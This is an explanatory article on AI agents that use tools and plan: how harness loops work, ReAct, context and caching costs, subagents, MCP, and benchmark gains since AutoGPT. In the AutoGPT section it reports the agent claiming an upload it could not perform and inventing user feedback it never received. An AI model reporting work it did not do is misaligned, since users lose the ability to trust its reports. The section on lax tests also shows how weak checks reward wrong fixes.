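# AI agents that plan and use tools: are they a real increase in capability?

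## What is an AI agent, and what is in dispute?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides during the work which action to take next and when to stop. Suppose a programmer has a piece of software whose automatic tests are failing. If she pastes the error message into a chatbot, it replies with a likely cause and a few corrected lines. She still has to find the right file, make the change, run the tests again and, if they still fail, come back with the new error. An agent given the instruction "fix the failing tests" does those things itself. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, describes a typical sequence in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If the tests still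 fail, the agent can repeat these steps.

People disagree about whether such systems really increase what AI can do or combine in a new way things that software and language models could already do. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using "agent" for quite different systems and "more capable" for quite different claims.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes one token at a time. Developers train it instead of programming its answers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that they train it on very large amounts of data, and that the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. A reasoning model is a language model trained further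 to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Neither can access a file or run a test on its own.

A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit, called the context window, covers both the text the model receives and the text it produces. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the limit affects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, including earlier actions and their results, so the text grows with every step, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions. When the text gets too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost in this kind of summary.

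A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. To call a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. Other software executes the call and returns the result as text. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tools, the loop that keeps calling the model, and the management of the history. Many papers call this a "scaffold". In the definition of an agent, "decides" means little more than that the model's text determines what the harness does next.

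A plan is a sequence of actions or subgoals that the system decides on before it acts. It can be just a list in the context window. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its plan, alongside the one for running commands. Claude Code has a mode in which the model explores a project and proposes a plan without editing any source files. But an agent can also work without a plan, choosing each step based on the result of the last one, so using tools and planning are separate properties, even though product announcements tend to mention them together.

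### Workflows, agents and a contested word

In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang draw a useful distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order in which models and tools run, while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". One of their example workflows has a model write an outline, checks the outline against certain criteria, and then has the model write the document. The model writes all the text but doesn't choose the next step. Schluntz and Zhang say agents suit open-ended problems, where the number of steps is hard or impossible to predict.

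The line between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one pattern that the same guide calls a workflow, a central model chooses how to divide a task and passes the parts to other model calls. The code sets the general structure of the process, but the model determines much of the content, so one could reasonably call such a system either a workflow or an agent.

Many people who say "agent" do not draw this line. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog post recommending the Anthropic guide, complained that most people who use the term seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition. He had once asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which an AI model then sorted into 13 groups. A few months later, Fortune (2025) quoted the news site TechCrunch as saying that the term had become "diluted to the point of meaninglessness". The problem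 dates back to at least 1994. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, cites a remark from that year that researchers on agents are embarrassed by the question of what an agent is, just as the rest of AI is embarrassed by the question of what intelligence is.

In that later post, Willison thought the definition was close to settled, at least among people who build these systems. He defined an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He made an exception for business audiences, who often mean a replacement for an employee. He also singled out OpenAI, which used the word for any AI that works independently, for a feature that operates a web browser, and for a programming library that does fit his definition.

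The terminology is partly settled at best. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (October 2026) finds that usage still has not converged, and itself adopts a minimal definition under which any component that takes a prompt and returns a response is an agent, with or without tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for something larger, generally several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. Anthropic's own usage has also varied. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition suits the part of the study that covers software built by thousands of outside customers, where Anthropic could examine tool calls only one at a time. But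 it would also include many systems that the company's 2024 guide calls workflows.

A survey in which companies report disappointing "agents" and an experiment in which "agents" complete difficult programming tasks may cover different kinds of software. If so, neither result is evidence against the other.

AI agents are hard to define partly because agency comes in degrees. *What are agents?*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, places systems on a scale according to how much the model's output controls the course of the program. A version of the guide's running example, a website that sells surfing trips, can illustrate three points on the scale.

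- **A fixed pipeline with one model call.** The site's code takes each customer message, has the model translate it, and stores the translation. Whatever the model writes, the same line of code runs next.
- **A router.** The model reads the message and labels it as a question about trips or a request to talk to sales. The code then opens a search page or a contact form. The programmer wrote both branches, and the model picks one.
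- **An open loop.** A customer can come on Monday but has forgotten a passport, may be delayed until Wednesday, and wants to know about surfing on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. Neither branch will do. A model with access to weather forecasts, travel distances, the staff schedule and the company's documents looks something up, reads the result, decides what to look up next, and stops when it has enough for an answer. The programmer supplied the tools and the loop, and nobody wrote the sequence.

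Under the definitions used here, the pipeline and the router are workflows and the open loop is an agent. The scale measures how much control the model has, which does not determine how capable the system is. A weak model may make no progress in an open loop, and a strong model can solve a hard problem in a single call.

### Three claims about capability

Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, observes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people talking about AI and coding often fail to distinguish between the model, its reasoning behaviour and the agent product. Similarly, the claim that agents are "more capable" can mean at least three things.

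**(a) The model itself is more able.** This claim is about the trained program, apart from the software around it. Researchers can test it by comparing an older model with a newer one, either in the same harness or without one.

**(b) The model and its harness can do tasks that the model alone cannot.** This claim is tested by keeping the same model and adding the tools and the loop. It is trivially true, since a model without tools cannot edit a file. A more informative comparison is with a model plus a patient person who runs each suggested command and pastes the result back into the chat, as the programmer did in the opening example. If she and the model would have reached the same fix, the agent has saved her labour but has not made a new kind of task possible. If the job takes three hundred such exchanges, hardly anyone would finish it by hand, and the distinction between saving labour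 and making a new task possible begins to matter less.

**(c) The system delivers more useful work in practice.** Whether this is true depends on what people ask for, how much of the output they have to check or redo, and the total cost. Testing it requires looking at real work.

Each of these can be true while another is false. An unchanged model may do more once it can run the code it writes, which is (b) without (a). Raschka finds that good harnesses make models feel much stronger than in a plain chat window. He also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that a leading open model in a similar harness could match the commercial coding agents of early 2026. If he is right, we can learn little about (a) by comparing finished products. Conversely, a better model may gain nothing from tools on questions it can already answer without them.

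The gap between (b) and (c) has drawn the most comment, and two of the sources explain it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Anthropic's usage study attributes the gap to how people use agents. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted just over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Yet METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of that period, would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human nearly five hours.

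Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are a poor match, because METR's measures how long a person would need and its own measures how long the software ran. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. The study's finding that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, seems more telling. It suggests that product improvements and users' growing trust changed practice, alongside any change in the models. Someone looking only at (a) would miss this kind of change in (c).

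### The two cases

People who think agents are a real leap mostly argue from (a) and (b), while people who think they are old automation under a new name mostly argue from (c) and from what companies actually sell. The strongest versions of the two positions are roughly as follows.

*A real leap.* Until recently, a program could handle only the situations its author had foreseen, and programmers dealt with complexity by adding branches. Hugging Face argues that most real tasks do not fit a sequence of steps fixed in advance. An agent works out the sequence itself, so software can take on those tasks for the first time. It can notice that an attempt has failed, try something else and keep going until the job is done. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses, lists this error recovery and persistence among the things that make agents powerful. An agent produces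 finished work, such as changed code on the user's machine, where a chatbot would have given advice. The harness is often little more than a model using tools in a loop, and the same loop can fix a bug, search the web or write documentation without new code for each task. Loops are as old as programming, so if this one now works, the most likely reason is that models have become good enough at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

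*Old workflows repackaged.* The software around the model is all familiar, and the model still turns text into text. Much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" is a set of model calls strung together by ordinary code. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) offers a "realist" definition of agentic AI as a way to deliver multi-step AI tools to businesses, and points out that Nvidia, which promotes a grander definition, stands to profit from adoption. Companies that build agents also recommend simpler systems. Anthropic told developers in 2024 that the most successful teams it had worked with used simple patterns, that one well-prepared model call is usually enough for many applications, and that agents bring higher costs and errors that can compound. Hugging Face calls agents "often overkill" and recommends plain code wherever a fixed sequence of steps covers the requests, because plain code does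 not make unpredictable mistakes. The showcase for agents is programming, where the system can use automatic tests to check whether it has succeeded, but most office work has no such tests. Companies have automated multi-step office processes for decades, and on this view they are now doing it with a component that is more flexible but costs more to run and is harder to predict.

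## How does a language model act through tools?

The language model inside an agent only writes text, and the harness carries out the tool calls in that text. A tool call that requests a test run might look like this: `{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`. Each time the harness runs the model, it sends the system prompt, the user's task, the record of what has happened so far, and a description of the available tools and their arguments, which allows the model to name a suitable tool.

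### The agent loop

The harness repeats a short cycle until the model stops asking for tools or the run hits a limit:

```
history = [system prompt, tool descriptions, task]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)             # the model writes text
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                   # finished
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = execute(tool call)    # other software acts
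        append result to history
    if steps, cost or time exceed the limit:
        stop
```

The model doesn't change from one pass to the next, so it can respond to a failed test only because the harness has added the failure message to `history`.

Some real agents are not much longer than this. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, a research program called mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. Most of the extra code is for things such as safety, user interfaces and extensions, and all eleven run a variation of the same cycle.

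Harnesses differ more in how they stop. Normally the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also stops after 100 turns by default, and it aborts if the model makes five identical tool calls. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source harness, has no cap. Hermes, from Nous Research, can continue the loop after the model replies without a tool call if the model has changed code and hasn't run a check since.

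Because the model receives only text, it cannot directly observe whether an action took place. *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut's 2026 study of 13 open-source coding agents, found that one version of Agentless, a program for repairing software, gives the model an editing tool that always reports that the edit succeeded. The program collects the requested edits and applies them later. A reply that breaks off at the length limit can also contain a half-written tool call that looks valid, and software might execute it. Pi therefore refuses to execute any tool call from such a reply.

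### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a program splits restaurant bills in whole pence, and one of its tests fails. The user asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent's trajectory might run as follows.

| Step | What the model asks for | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | Failure: the shares of a 1000p bill split three ways add up to 999, expected 1000 |
| 2 | Search the project for `split_bill` | Found in `billing.py` |
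| 3 | Read `billing.py` | The code computes `total // people`, which rounds down, and charges everyone that amount |
| 4 | Edit the file to round up instead | Edit applied |
| 5 | Run the test again | Failure: the shares add up to 1002, expected 1000 |
| 6 | Edit the file to round down, then charge the leftover pence one each to the first few people | Edit applied |
| 7 | Run all the tests | All pass |
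| 8 | Nothing: the model writes a short explanation of the fix | The loop ends |

The edit at step 4 was a plausible guess, and a chatbot might have offered it as the answer. Here the test output showed that it was wrong and hinted at the right fix, since an overshoot of two pence means that only one of the three people should pay an extra penny. The loop depends on the quality of this feedback. If the test had checked only that the shares covered the bill, the edit would have passed, and the customers would have paid two pence too much.

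### ReAct: reasoning between actions

Before a tool call, the model often writes a sentence or two of reasoning, for instance that rounding down has lost a penny. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed alternating such reasoning with actions. In the paper's notation, an agent at time *t* chooses an action from a set *A*, based on a context *c*(*t*) of earlier observations and actions. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L*, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world or produce an observation. It only extends the context, so that *c*(*t*+1) = (*c*(*t*), thought), which can change what the model writes next.

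"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested whether a language model completes tasks better when it writes out thoughts as well as actions. The experiments used Google's PaLM-540B, mainly with a few handwritten examples of thoughts and actions in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding an object and cleaning it, the model completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six ReAct prompts. With the best prompt whose examples left out the thoughts, it completed 45%. Without thoughts, the model failed to divide goals into subgoals or lost track of the state of the game.

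The results for answering questions were more mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct with a simple Wikipedia tool answered 27.4% of questions exactly right, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning without tools. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct did better, getting 60.9% right compared with 56.3%.

Yao and colleagues then examined 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% without tools. Uninformative searches caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. The search tool was deliberately crude and returned only the first five sentences of a page, so a better one might have helped.

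*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct worked in the household game because the examples in the prompt closely resembled the task. It finds that neither the alternation of reasoning and action nor the specific content of the reasoning was responsible, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could affect the results. The paper's explanation is plausible, since Yao and colleagues chose examples of the same type as each test task. Their comparison with and without thoughts does not fully rule it out, because the thoughts in the examples also spelled out the subgoals for that type of task.

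Neither result is much evidence of how well current models reason while they act. Coding agents still use the loop, though. Rombaut classifies seven of the 13 coding agents as mainly sequential ReAct loops, and several others run such a loop inside a larger process. Gemini CLI's check for identical tool calls is meant to catch the kind of repetition that Yao and colleagues saw.

### The cost of a long history

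The agent sends the history again on every pass through the loop. Daniel Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) notes that Codex does this on purpose instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to remember earlier requests. This lets business customers require that OpenAI retain none of their data.

Long runs are expensive because each step resends the whole history. If each step adds *s* tokens, then *n* steps send *s* + 2*s* + … + *ns* = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps send 2.55 million tokens, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the run to 100 steps roughly quadruples the total, to 10.1 million. Each step also resends the system prompt and tool descriptions, which these figures leave out.

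Prompt caching reduces the cost of running the model. The provider stores its computations on text it has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with exactly the same text. According to InfoQ (2026), reporting on OpenAI's account of Codex, this makes the cost grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. Daniel Vaughan's *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving on input tokens at up to 90%.

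Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The 50-step run uses 100,000 new tokens at full price and 2.45 million cached tokens at a tenth, so it costs as much as 345,000 uncached tokens. The 100-step run costs as much as 1.19 million, still about three and a half times as much. The amount of new text to process grows linearly with the number of steps, but under this kind of pricing the bill still grows faster.

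Caching also doesn't shorten the history, which will eventually be too long for the context window. Most harnesses therefore have a model summarise the older part, which developers call compaction. If the harness in the same example replaced the history with a 4,000-token summary whenever the history reached 40,000 tokens, it would send about 1.04 million tokens over the 50 steps, plus about 80,000 to produce the two summaries. Since no request would exceed 40,000 tokens, the total would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

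Summarising the history loses information, and harnesses try to limit the loss in different ways. Gemini CLI starts compressing when the history passes half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. In the version Rombaut studied, it then prompts the model to check the summary for critical omissions. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary to preserve the original goals. OpenCode, an open-source agent, removes old tool outputs before it summarises anything. Mini-SWE-agent does none of this and crashes if the history overflows the context window.

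Shortening the history can also make caching less effective. If a harness dropped the oldest tool result at every step, the text near the start of the request would keep changing, and the provider could reuse little of its earlier work. Rombaut found that SWE-agent, another research system, has a setting that drops old results in batches, so the beginning of the request stays the same for several steps.

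### Who drives the loop, and with which tools?

The two source-code studies show how much designs vary, but neither tested which design works best. Their tool counts are approximate, since they examined different versions and counted differently. Barbaste and colleagues relied on a circulated copy of Claude Code's source code from March 2026, because Anthropic does not publish it. The table combines both studies' findings for six systems.

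| System | Who chooses the next step | Tools the model can call | Subagents | When the history gets long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Mostly the user | None | No | Summarises older messages |
| Agentless | The harness | 0–1 | No | Keeps no running history |
| mini-SWE-agent | The model | 1 (a shell) | No | Crashes on overflow |
| Mistral Vibe | The model | 12 or more | One at a time | Summarises |
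| Codex | The model | 25–30 | In parallel | Summarises |
| Claude Code | The model | 43 | In parallel | Summarises |

Rombaut calls who controls the loop arguably the most fundamental distinction. In Aider, the user selects the files and the model writes edits as plain text. The program applies them, runs the available checks and tests, and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default. Agentless runs ten stages in a fixed order, narrowing down the bug's location, generating 20 candidate fixes by default and picking one by majority vote. It is a workflow by the distinction drawn earlier, even though it appears in a study of coding agents. In nine of the 13 systems Rombaut studied, the model chooses the tools and controls the exploration.

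Having fewer tools doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do. Rombaut finds that all the model-driven systems can read, search, edit and execute code. Mini-SWE-agent does all four with a single tool, a shell that runs any command the model writes.

Giving a model separate tools instead of only a shell mainly gives the harness more control. Each of Claude Code's tools specifies how to check its arguments, whether it needs the user's permission, and whether it can safely run alongside others. The harness can then run several file reads at once and run edits one at a time. With only a shell, it would have to work out from the text of a command whether that command reads a file or deletes it.

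Every tool description takes up space in the context window, so Claude Code and Codex leave some descriptions out at first and give the model a tool to search for them.

A tool's design can also prevent mistakes. When Anthropic built an agent for a software-repair benchmark, the model made errors with relative file paths after the agent had moved to another directory. The developers changed the tool to require full paths, and the errors stopped. They also warn against formats that are awkward to write one token at a time, such as a standard "diff", which states how many lines will change before it gives the new lines.

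Some tools do nothing outside the conversation. OpenHands, another open-source agent, has a "think" tool that only records reasoning, much like a thought in ReAct. Claude Code has a tool for writing a to-do list. The harness can show the list to the user, but the list affects the model only as more text in the history.

### Subagents

A subagent is a second agent loop that the first one starts through a tool call. The main model writes a task, such as "find every place where the program rounds money". In the usual design, the harness opens a new history with that task, runs the loop, and returns the subagent's final answer as the tool result. The main history then gains one answer instead of every search result and file the subagent read.

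Subagents are appealing partly because they shorten the history that the main agent resends at every step. If a subagent handled the first 20 of the 50 steps and returned a 2,000-token answer, it would send 420,000 tokens. The main agent would send 992,000 over 31 steps, one to delegate and 30 to finish. The total would be 1.41 million tokens, compared with 2.55 million for a single loop, before caching. The reduction disappears if the answer omits something important and the main agent has to search again.

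Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support several agents, but their rules differ. Mistral Vibe waits for each subagent to finish, and by default allows only a read-only type for exploring code. Codex can pass a subagent the whole earlier conversation or just the most recent turns, without the intermediate tool calls. Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents. Hermes runs at most three subagents at once by default, forbids them to start others unless the user changes the settings, and never gives them a tool that the main agent lacks.

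Running agents in parallel can save time but can also use many more tokens. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Because the baseline is an ordinary chat, this figure does not measure how many more tokens the system used than a single agent would.

### The Model Context Protocol

A harness can run a shell command on the user's machine, but it needs another way to reach a company's customer database or calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for such connections. The owner of the database runs a small program, called a server, that lists the tools it offers. The harness adds their descriptions to the model's input. When the model writes a call to one of these tools, the harness forwards it to the server and appends the reply to the history,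 as it would a built-in tool's output. Any harness that supports the protocol can use the same server.

MCP standardises how messages are sent, but each server defines what its tools do. The order in which a harness lists those tools can affect caching. InfoQ reports that Codex's first version of MCP support had a bug that listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which changed the start of the request and caused cache misses.

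Eight of the eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering* support the protocol. Pi's developers reject it and instead recommend writing an ordinary command-line program with a page of instructions. The model can read the instructions and then run the program through the shell.

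## What changed between AutoGPT and today's coding agents?

The agent loop existed before agents worked well. Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program, on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It ran GPT-4 in much the same cycle that harnesses use today. AutoGPT's documentation calls the concept "fairly simple".

AutoGPT rarely produced anything useful. By September 2026, a loop of about a hundred lines of code was solving nearly every task in a benchmark of real software bugs. Comparing the two helps show what was missing in 2023.

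### AutoGPT and how it failed

A user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals. At each step, GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and one command. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces a step from an agent meant to build a to-do list website. The plan had three lines, the criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for the latest version of a programming framework. The user then approved either that command or the next hundred at once. Other commands could read and write files, run code, generate images and start further agents.

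GPT-4's usual context window held only 8,000 tokens, so AutoGPT kept earlier steps in a vector database. This kind of database stores each piece of text as a list of numbers, which lets software search for the pieces closest in meaning to the current step. AutoGPT's prompt therefore contained passages that resembled the current step rather than a record of what the model had already done. BabyAGI, a simpler program built around a task list, appeared at about the same time, and Fortune (2023) reports that its creator's original version didn't carry out the tasks.

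People tried AutoGPT on many kinds of tasks. New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes an entrepreneur who said he had given it access to his bank account and email so it could save him money, and another user who had it sign cryptocurrency transactions. Someone told a version named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

In April 2023, a reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT to build a three-page website for an invented web design company. It produced the pages after 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The privacy policy listed personal data the company might collect, although the reviewer had specified that it collects no user data. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers that the reviewer had never mentioned. AutoGPT also proposed uploading the pages to a server, although it had no password and apparently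 no tool for doing so, and a later step referred to its "successes" with the transfer. In another session, it planned to test a tutorial on a group of users. About ten seconds after the reviewer approved the plan, it reported that it had revised the text in response to the users' feedback.

In those last two cases the loop had stopped doing its job, because the model had written the results itself.

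The other common complaint was that AutoGPT repeated itself. Xiao cites users whose copies were still looping after a whole night, and blames both the small set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into parts. Later evidence favours the second explanation, since AutoGPT could already run code, and mini-SWE-agent, the hundred-line program described earlier, now does well with only a shell.

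These failures were also expensive. Xiao estimated that a step cost $0.288 if it filled the 8,000-token window, so a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40. This estimate is high because early steps would not fill the window. He also objected that AutoGPT saved nothing reusable, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay the same again for a Thanksgiving one. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

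### The first scores

Early benchmark results fit these accounts. They are now only of historical interest, but they give a starting point.

*GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) tested AutoGPT on questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores of 91% for humans, 5% for AutoGPT with GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-4 alone. Adding AutoGPT's loop to GPT-4 therefore gained about three correct answers out of roughly 300 questions. It helped on the easiest level, where AutoGPT scored 15% and GPT-4 alone scored 10%. On the middle level AutoGPT did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, and neither answered any of the hardest questions. GPT-4 scored 14.6% when a person chose suitable plugins for each question. Although the two setups had different tools, this result suggests that much of AutoGPT's difficulty was in choosing and using tools.

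GPT-4 in a basic setup completed 14.9% of the tasks on WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fix 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 public Python projects. The best model, Claude 2, fixed 1.96%. The benchmark's website lists a score of 12.47% for an early agent, SWE-agent, in March 2024.

Scores then rose quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on GAIA's public questions in a general-purpose harness. Both the model and the harness had changed by then, so we can't tell from this figure which of them caused the increase.

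### What changed in the models

**Training on tool calls.** GPT-4 had to follow AutoGPT's command format from instructions in the prompt. Toolformer, a 2023 research system from Meta, showed that a model could learn to make tool calls during training. The researchers had a model insert possible calls, for instance to a calculator, at many points in ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it if seeing the result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set amount, compared with both making no call and making the call without seeing its result. They then trained the model further on the text with these calls included.

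Toolformer learned when a single tool call would help, but it could not use one tool's output as another's input, so it was not an agent in the present sense. Developers have since made tool calling a standard model feature, and harnesses have adopted it. The first version of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while the second uses the model's built-in tool calling.

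**Longer context windows.** If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an 8,000-token window has room for at most four steps. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* traces the increase in maximum window size from 32,000 tokens for the original GPT-4 to 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 400,000 for GPT-5, with Google's Gemini 1.5 reaching a million in early 2024. A coding agent can now usually keep the exact error message and the file it is editing in its context window, whereas AutoGPT depended on a similarity search. Developers have also begun to train models to keep working when the window fills up. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction.

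OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, could write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1, on mathematics and programming problems that software can check. During training, R1's reasoning grew longer, and without being programmed to, the model began to go back over earlier steps and try alternatives, as an agent needs to do when a command fails.

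**Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.** This is training by trial and error on tasks that software can mark. For a coding agent, it can work like this, using the bill-splitting bug from earlier:

1. *Attempt.* The training software gives the model a copy of the project and lets it run the agent loop, say eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight trajectories differ.
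2. *Check.* At the end of each trajectory the software runs the tests.
3. *Reward.* A trajectory scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose two of the eight pass, so the average is 0.25. The successful trajectories are each 0.75 above average and the failures are each 0.25 below it.
4. *Update.* The training procedure adjusts the model to make what it wrote in the successful trajectories slightly more likely, and what it wrote in the failures slightly less likely. Then it moves on to another task.

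In a simple version, the change to the model's parameters *θ* is proportional to

Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) Σₜ ∇ log *π*(*a*ᵢₜ | *h*ᵢₜ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for trajectory *i*, *r̄* is the average reward, and *π*(*a*ᵢₜ | *h*ᵢₜ) is the probability that the model writes *a*ᵢₜ at step *t* given the history *h*ᵢₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing *θ* raises that probability fastest. Tool results are part of the history, but the update doesn't train the model to write them, because other software produced them.

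Nobody has to label the good steps. If successful trajectories more often include rerunning the tests after an edit, training over many tasks makes that habit more likely. The method does need some successes, because if all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is one reason reasoning and reinforcement learning helped each other. As models reasoned better, they began to succeed occasionally on harder tasks, and developers could then train on those tasks. The method also depends on the quality of the check. The laxer test imagined earlier would give full reward for rounding everyone's share up.

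Understanding AI gives a plausible explanation of why this kind of training matters for agents. Models like GPT-4 learned mainly by imitating human-written text, which contains few examples of how to recover from the model's own mistakes. A small error put the model in a less familiar situation, where it was more likely to make another. Training by trial and error includes those situations. The article cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities taught a model new problems either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. On problems unlike the training examples, the model trained by imitation got worse with more training, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar problems.

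This was not a test of AutoGPT, and the article presents its diagnosis of AutoGPT as the author's opinion. AI companies have also published too little about their training for anyone to separate the effects of these four changes. The timing suggests that reasoning models were not the only cause of the improvement. Eric Simons, whose company makes the app-building tool Bolt.new, said the company had tried to build such a product in early 2024 and found the models' code too inaccurate. It succeeded with models released in the middle of that year, before o1.

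### The same harness with newer models

A better version of Simons's informal experiment keeps the harness fixed and changes only the model. The maintainers of SWE-bench do this with mini-SWE-agent, using the same configuration for every model, according to their SWE-bench Verified page. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the original benchmark that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and correct tests.

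*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 52.8% of the 500 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, solved 76.8%, which is 120 more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The latest comparable figure is 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September. Vals AI, a company that tests models, also used mini-SWE-agent. It has now retired the benchmark because models do so well on it. It scored Opus 4.5 at 76.4%, almost the same as the figure in Guo and colleagues' survey, so differences between the two testers probably explain little of the later rise.

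The table adds similar comparisons from other harnesses. The Opus 5 comparison is Vals AI's, and the rest come from Guo and colleagues.

| Harness | Benchmark | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 76.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5: 76.4% | Claude Opus 5: 97.0% |
| SWE-agent with added tools | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 49.0% | Claude Opus 4: 73.2% |
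| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5: 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 64.7% |
| Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5: 49.6% | GPT-5.5: 82.2% |
| BrowserGym | WebArena | GPT-4: 23.5% | Gemini 3 Pro: 51.2% |

The BrowserGym row is especially useful because it includes GPT-4, the model that AutoGPT used. GPT-4 still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks when it ran in the same harness as later models.

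None of these comparisons is perfectly controlled. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended reasoning, and Guo and colleagues also report 74.4% for it at a medium setting. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, partly because the second version switched to built-in tool calls. Products such as Codex also change between model releases. But these differences look too small to explain gains of 20 to 30 points that recur across companies, harnesses and kinds of task.

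The spread within Vals AI's list is even wider. In the same harness, the weakest of the listed models, Command A, solved 7.8%. Clearly the loop by itself does not make a system capable. (Changing the harness around a fixed model can also move scores by 10 points or more, which is a separate matter.)

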